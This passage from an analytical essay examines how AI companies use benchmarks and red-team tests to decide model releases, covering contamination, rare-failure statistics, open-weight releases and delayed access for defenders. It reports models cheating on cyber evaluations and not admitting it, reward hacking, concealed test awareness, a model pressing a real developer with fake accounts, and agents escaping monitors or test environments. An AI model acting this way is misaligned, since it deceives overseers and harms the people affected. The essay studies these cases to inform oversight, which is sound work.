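Customers' demand for safety could give companies another reason to release early. Customers cannot see private tests, so they may trust the product that has been on the market longest without a disaster. Choi and colleagues note that the first company's larger market share could partly be a reward for proven safety. This incentive would not arise if customers could also see credible results from before the launch.

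Reputation has mattered more since the incidents of summer 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development after researchers left the company and voiced fears about the technology. He promised to embed independent evaluators, and Altman quickly followed. Companies can therefore compete over safety commitments as well as benchmark scores. Outsiders can compare these promises much more easily than they can compare what the evaluators get to see.

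## How well do benchmarks and red-team tests measure risk?

A test is most useful to a release committee if it measures the harm in question, gives similar results when someone else repeats it, is hard to game, and predicts what the model will do in use. Public benchmarks are the easiest to repeat, because anyone can run the same questions again. Red-teamers can look for the particular harm a company fears, even if no benchmark covers it, but a second team may struggle to repeat their work. Neither method reliably predicts how a model will behave in use.

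### Training on the test

Developers train models on much of the internet, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks often end up. A model that has seen them can score well from memory. Truong and colleagues cite a check of GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model solved all ten problems that were several years old but none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

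This problem, called contamination, affects release decisions differently depending on the benchmark. It makes a model look more capable on a coding test and safer on a test of refusals. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution.

A developer can also inflate a score without training on the questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average.

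Models sometimes cheat on tests. UK AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, bypassed network restrictions and probed the software that ran the test. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, but it also provides direct evidence of how the model treats rules, which a company loses if it records only the final score.

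### Tests that become too easy

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which an easy test format probably hid an increase in a dangerous skill. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with a single correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent.

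When tests saturate, companies also have to rely more on judgement, as Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview system card. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, and the company still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

Once a test is saturated, a company must either use a harder one or assume that the model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI has sometimes done.

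### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study led by the Center for AI Safety, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. More capable models scored better on many of the safety benchmarks. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a more capable model, without doing any safety work, and present the result as progress on safety.

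Newer behavioural tests suggest that some safety measures don't follow this pattern. In UK AISI's experiments, models' rate of cheating did not track their ability, and the institute thinks it depends more on how developers train them. However, the institute tested only five models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship between cheating and ability.

The security company Gray Swan compares more models in its public Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of the tests covers reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the actual task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Differences in ability probably don't explain all of a gap that wide.

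A good result on one such test is weak evidence about other faults. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate in Gray Swan's comparison, yet OpenAI's own tests found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of its reports. The reward hacking test also has only 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that even a low rate adds up when agents have many opportunities to reward hack each day.

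Companies and researchers use very different tests to support the same claim that a model is safe to release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight widely used sets of tests. One measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice exam about safety. A model could do well on both and still help someone who asked for a weapon.

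Kaur also compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This difference does not necessarily count against the benchmarks, because a collection of attacks should differ from ordinary use. A comparison with real attacks would be more informative, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

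### What does a clean result prove?

Even a test that measures the right harm can miss a rare failure. Suppose that testers run 300 independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

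If a model passes all of about 300 red-team tests, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. Over 10 million uses, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 100,000 failures, but the test results are also consistent with none. When there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so testers would need about 3 million clean tests to lower it to one in a million.

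Kaur calculated how often a model with a fault would show no failures in a test. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
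| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A clean result should also reassure a committee less when the harm is rare. Suppose the committee wants to know whether a model fails 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the time. If the model passes 520 tests without a failure, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. But if the two possible rates are 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, the same result reduces the odds by less than 3 per cent.

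At the common rates, testers would expect about five failures in the 520 tests from the worse model and two or three from the better one, so seeing only one is a reason to worry less. But at the rare rates, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is the worse one.

A large public benchmark can deserve more weight than a red-teamer's single example when faults are frequent and minor, but the example deserves more when the harm is rare and catastrophic. If a red-teamer gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon, and someone else reproduces the result, the release committee knows that the model can do it, however many harmless answers it gave in other tests.

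The evidence a committee needs also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the committee starts out thinking the higher and lower failure rates equally likely. It would need 915 tests without a failure if the higher rate was 1 per cent, and more than 92,000 if it was 0.01 per cent. Kaur assumed these rates rather than measured them, but the contrast between common and rare harms does not depend on the exact figures.

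Benchmarks usually provide less evidence than their size suggests, because their authors often write many variations of the same prompt. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. With m variations of each prompt and a correlation of ρ between the answers to them, n tests are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If each prompt has 25 variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, then 300 tests provide about as much information as 88 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore rises from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent.

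Testers need even more data to show that a new model is safer than the last one. They would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23 per cent. A company that reports no significant difference between two models on a test of that size may have missed a twofold change in risk.

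### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that future uses resemble the tests and that one attempt does not affect the next. Neither assumption holds for an attacker, who can learn from ten refusals and write a better eleventh request. Once a request works, the attacker can reuse it and share it, and the model may then fail close to 100 per cent of the time for anyone who uses it. The 1 per cent limit from 300 clean tests does not cover requests unlike any of those 300.

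Red-teamers adapt too, which makes them better at finding faults but makes their failures harder to interpret. By Kaur's reasoning, an expert who tries 100 prompts, changing each in response to the last answer, has run only one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. A second trial requires a different person to start again without knowing what the first one learned. If three independent campaigns all fail, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the chance that the next one will succeed. Companies often report how many hours red-teamers spent on a model, but the number of independent campaigns would be more useful.

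Even a few red-team campaigns can be good evidence if their results would differ between safe and unsafe models. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85 per cent of the safe models, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third, and a successful one barely raises them.

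The Fable 5 jailbreak that worried US officials in June 2026 was probably weak evidence that the model added risk, since Anthropic reported that less capable models could do the same tasks.

Companies could estimate how often a red team finds a dangerous ability by giving it a model known to have one. Developers often build such models, but Kaur found that almost none report how often their testers find the ability. Estimating how often a team would wrongly flag a safe model is harder, because someone first has to establish that the model is safe.

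### Models that recognise a test

Benchmarks and red-teaming are both less reliable predictors of a model's behaviour in use when the model suspects it is being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to figures the institute published in December, as reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

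A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice. It found such cases in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

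Testers who read only a model's answers will miss most cases in which it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Many people expect models to behave better when they detect a test, and some experiments support this. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and less common when they added it.

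OpenAI found the opposite in a study of whether models respect warnings. All six models did better in real coding work than in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning look like the right answer. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers matched test cases with real ones only approximately.

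A company therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its test results. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use. A company could therefore use the test to check whether a new model is safer than the last, but not whether its failure rate is below a fixed limit, because the test got failure rates wrong.

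Test awareness also makes Kaur's statistics harder to interpret. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, hundreds of clean results may be evidence of only one decision.

Bad behaviour in a test is a warning even if the model believed that nothing in the test was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic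 and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

UK AISI's December results suggest that problems missed in testing are also becoming harder to catch after release. The institute told models to try to escape from simulated secure environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

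*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### What outsiders found in developers' reports

Outsiders can judge a test only if the developer describes it properly. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

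The most serious omission for a release decision is the score that would make the company reconsider. If the company hasn't stated one, outsiders can't tell whether any score would have changed the decision.

Some omissions made a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic reported results from a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without showing what kind of question it contained, so readers could not tell whether it measured the ability to recall facts or the much more worrying ability to plan an attack.

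The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, so reports from other companies were probably worse.

Red-team results have similar gaps. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tests. It came from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, and the card does not give the total number of harmful answers, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would have received one.

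Outside reviewers with private access can also check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR could reach that conclusion without showing that the model was dangerous, because a company can be right about a risk without adequately supporting its claim.

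In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR published a review of the report and a separate study based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. The review found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. The study estimated that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

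These two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR's data also included models that Anthropic finished training after the August report, so some of the acceleration may have happened after that report.

The public scores had not shown this acceleration clearly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with released models alone, one could argue that the pace had changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. The scores of unreleased models ruled that out. METR was using a benchmark index, so its advantage came from access to unreleased models rather than from a better kind of test.

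Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the study harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a second reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality.

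### Secret questions, public methods

Truong and colleagues propose that benchmark organisers keep their questions secret but publish what each test measures, how they score it and the evidence that it works. The SAT, the American university admissions exam, works roughly like this. Students don't see the questions in advance, but the College Board publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI safety tests rarely come with comparable evidence that a good score predicts safe behaviour after release.

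Keeping tests secret can also give developers a reason to prepare more broadly. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to improve at anything else. But if the evaluator chooses at random from a private list, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. It may even prepare for dangers that it knows about and the evaluator does not, if it believes the evaluator might test for them.

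The advantage fades as the developer learns which tasks the evaluator tends to choose. Using fewer tasks each time reveals less but makes the scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks typically vary by 20 points, an average over four tasks has a typical error of 10 points, compared with 2 points for an average over 100.

In the model, the upper limit on society's loss from narrow preparation rises with the number of tasks revealed. With 1,000 possible tasks, revealing 10 a week brings this limit to 34 per cent of its maximum after a year, and revealing 100 a week brings it to 84 per cent. New questions of the same kinds do not solve the problem, so the evaluator has to keep finding new kinds of task, which is expensive for a small organisation.

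Evaluators also have to send their questions to the model, and if it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question and use it in training. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but the developer may be unwilling to give them its most valuable weights.

A private benchmark also needs a trustworthy organization to hold its questions. Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboard, sells training data to AI developers, so its customers' models may have been trained on similar tasks even if nobody leaked a question. A government institute or an independently funded body would have less of a conflict of interest.

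Some researchers prefer that organisers publish tests in full so that outsiders can find badly written questions and wrong answers. Organisers could get much of this benefit by publishing an example of each kind of question at the start, with dangerous details removed, and the remaining questions when they retire the test. Outsiders could then check old results for mistakes, though the company would already have made its release decision.

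## Do release decisions track actual risk?

Because tests predict harm so imperfectly, the outcomes of past decisions matter. A company's release decisions track risk if it releases its safer models more freely and either holds back its riskier ones or gives them stronger safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes this standard for open-weight models, arguing that developers should base how openly they release a model on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

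A decision can turn out in four ways:

| | The model would cause serious harm | The model would cause little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Company releases it** | Too little caution; people suffer the harm | Right decision |
| **Company withholds it** | Right decision, but nobody sees the harm it prevented | Too much caution, but nobody sees that the model was harmless |

Outsiders can't observe what a withheld model would have done. Suppose one company withholds ten models that would all have caused serious harm, and another withholds ten that would have caused none. Both have the same record of ten unreleased models and no incidents.

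Released models are easier to judge than withheld ones, but a good outcome can be luck. A model with a one in ten chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none, but releasing it may still have been reckless. If a company adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, either the safeguards worked or the model was never very dangerous. The best evidence about withheld models comes from cases where the company later released the model or a competitor released something similar.

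### Did companies hold back GPT-2 and Mythos unnecessarily?

GPT-2 is the usual example of too much caution. OpenAI announced the text generator in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

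In hindsight, OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full model was probably unnecessary. But the delay did little harm, and each stage gave OpenAI some evidence about the next, since people who wanted to misuse the full model could have started with the smaller ones. OpenAI had no specific finding of danger, but it could not take back the weights once it published them. A delay like this can be reasonable even if the model turns out to be harmless.

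Anthropic had much more specific evidence when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Sceptics still suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reaches different conclusions about finding flaws in software and exploiting them.

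Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. The two models had looked alike because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

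The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws is weaker. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so they might have found many of these flaws with an older model and the same budget. In curl, heavily audited networking software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms overall and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

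Anthropic was therefore responding to a real jump in ability. Whether that jump justified delaying public release depends on how much damage attackers would have done in those months, which nobody can observe.

The April decision looks strict compared with what companies released later. In December, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, were far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. In every completed run, both Astra models solved the institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

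This could still be consistent with release decisions tracking risk. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions to selected testers. The simulation also doesn't show that the models could evade a competent security team. But as the models' underlying ability grows, public safety depends more on whether those safeguards work.

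### Open weights with weak safeguards

AISI points out that developers have fewer safeguards available once they publish a model's weights. If release decisions tracked risk, developers would be more careful with open-weight models than with equally capable closed models.

The Chinese company Z.ai showed no obvious caution in releasing GLM-5.2. It published no safety framework for the model and released the weights on 16 June 2026, four days after the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in the test, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark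 on it.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The safeguards did slightly better in biology, blocking some sensitive questions, though fewer than the US models CAISI tested for comparison. This result probably differs from SaferAI's because the questions were different. The difference matters little for anyone who runs the model on their own machines, because they can remove the safeguards.

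How reckless the release was depends on what it added to the tools attackers already had. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling to the public since February. Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded in writing a working attack on Firefox. Z.ai therefore gave attackers a moderately capable model that nobody could monitor or switch off. The resulting danger is permanent, though smaller than that of an unguarded Mythos.

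In July, the governments tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July and intended to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The White House had reportedly already told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, so the ban evidently had exceptions.

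| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that ran an attacker's own code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

These results suggest that K3 was much less dangerous than the best closed models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete that simulation only three months earlier. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so K3's success applies to small, badly protected organisations, of which there are a great many.

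Z.ai was more careful with its next model. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company tested the model with vetted security partners during the delay, then released the weights under a permissive licence. Z.ai did respond to the danger, but two weeks is very little time to prepare for a release that cannot be undone.

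Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's escaped models in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### Which models did attackers use?

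Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had combined automated hacking frameworks, many built for legitimate security testing, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

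This is the most direct evidence that open-weight releases have contributed to harm, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. The NCSC did not estimate how many attacks used open models, and resold access is usually to a closed model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at about the time the rise began. That could be a coincidence, since attackers were also adopting frameworks like Artex, and the agency did not blame any particular model.

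Companies' own records cover only part of the misuse of AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, 67.3 per cent of which used AI to write malware, so closed models clearly contribute to attacks too. But Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and the more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models.

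The NCSC found that attackers were getting in through familiar weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently than before. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. A model far below OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking could have been used to carry them out. A company that restricts its best models for hacking and freely releases its mediocre ones may be tracking the risk of catastrophe quite well while missing the harm that attackers are already doing.

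### Harm before release

A release decision can't prevent harm that a model does before its release, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. He expects a capable misaligned model to do damage during training or internal testing.

Government testers have had the same problem. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* describes agents in a routine hacking test that had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. Testing under these conditions is more informative, but it also increases the harm agents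 can do if they escape, so a company that wants better private evidence about a dangerous model has to accept some of that risk.

In September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing incidents such as its agents' unauthorised access to government websites (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered evaluations as well as training. The company then resumed frontier training without live internet access. The pause and the new restrictions were more relevant to this kind of risk than the decision a week later to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because they applied to models that had not reached a release decision.

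A model can pose risks even if it is never released. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, some of which had been hard to contain in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Outsiders can't check the employees' opinions against test results. But if the employees are right, a company could withhold every dangerous model and appear cautious while the risk inside its own systems grew.

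### Giving defenders a head start

A company can give a new model to defenders first, instead of releasing it to everyone at once or withholding it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this is better than the alternatives. In the game, a company chooses how many weeks to keep the model from attackers, and defenders and attackers then race to find the same undiscovered software flaws.

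The attacker has a shorter route. To do damage, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it, which takes nine weeks in the model. Each week, each side attempts one step, and its AI model determines the chance of success. If the chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the expected time for the whole route is the sum of these:

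**expected time = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …**

For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues estimate a weekly chance of 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit. An attacker would thus need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for both sides, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model, gives:

| Who gets Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Who is ahead |
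|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving everyone the better model speeds up both sides but increases the attacker's lead, because more of the defender's work is in steps that it speeds up less. Defenders get ahead only if they have early access. The table simplifies the full model, in which an attacker can also study a shipped patch to learn how to attack users who have not installed it, and both sides may have to divide their time between several flaws.

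The company weighs the benefit to defenders against the cost of waiting:

**company's payoff = defenders' welfare − (cost per week × weeks of delay)**

Landolt and colleagues measure welfare in units of the damage from one week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw, and assume the company loses 0.05 units for each week it delays release. With two flaws, the best delay for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, that delay reduces defenders' losses by 3.48 units, while the company loses 1.2 units. It also reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

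Because the weekly chances are uncertain, the researchers drew 150 random sets of them for each of four upgrades from one model to a better one, such as from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws, depending on the upgrade. This shows that the recommendation holds across a wide range of assumptions about the models' abilities, provided that the rest of the game is realistic. The percentages don't measure the probability that the policy would work in the real world, or the share of attacks that early access would prevent, which averaged between 14 and 41 per cent.

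Several assumptions in the game favour early access. Defenders almost always benefit because they get a better tool while their opponents keep the old one, so the result depends on whether that benefit exceeds the cost of waiting. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost. They found early access best across the range of costs they examined, but the best length varied a lot. At three times the assumed cost, a 24-week delay would cost the company more than it saved defenders. The model also assumes that the company counts defenders' losses as its own, which a real company might not do.

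The weekly chances of success are estimates rather than measurements. GPT-5.1 produced them from benchmark results while playing five personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. This calculation therefore also depends on public scores, which appear uninformative about many dangers.

The game's most serious omission is other developers. Its attackers have to wait until the company releases its model, but real attackers could switch to a competitor's. CAISI assessed that an open-weight model matched Opus 4.6's hacking ability after about four months. If Mythos Preview's lead had been that short, attackers would have caught up before the 24 weeks ended. The game also treats defenders as one player who gets the model at once, and it assumes the model is never leaked or stolen. A small hospital outside Anthropic's programme benefits only if its software suppliers are in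 the programme, and only after the hospital installs their patches.

Anthropic gave defenders a head start of nine weeks, from 7 April until it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. That is less than half the length recommended in the game model, which leaves out safeguards. Fable 5 had safeguards, so attackers did not get the full abilities of Mythos at launch. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox during its early access, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may reflect more searching, as Epoch AI cautions about the programme as a whole, but each patch still removed a flaw that an attacker could have used.

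### Can delay make things worse?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the summer of 2026, argues that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. Its main concern is that a company could internally use a model with bad goals to build its successor, whose goals would depend on the model that built it. By the time the company decides whether to release a successor powerful enough to take control from people, that system may be able to fake good behaviour, influence the decision or escape, in which case safety tests at release would come too late.

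Delay also widens the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can see. Governments, safety researchers and rival companies then know less about what is coming, and power concentrates in the few organisations that have the best systems. In METR's November study of Anthropic, for example, the public scores of released models did not clearly show how fast the company was progressing. According to the post, letting a few partners use a model would not help much, because most of the benefits come from wide access.

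The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, though its effect over one to five years is unclear. Public release also lets rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which the post says may be the biggest drawback. And a company that gets used to delaying releases may find it easier to delay development later. The post still tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since the company did not think the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe.

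That standard is too high for deciding whether to release a hacking tool. Attacks on hospitals and power grids could do great damage without threatening civilisation, and Epoch AI expected that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The argument about internal use is stronger. The incidents of July and September partly support it because unreleased models did harm, but they don't show that public release would have prevented any of that harm.

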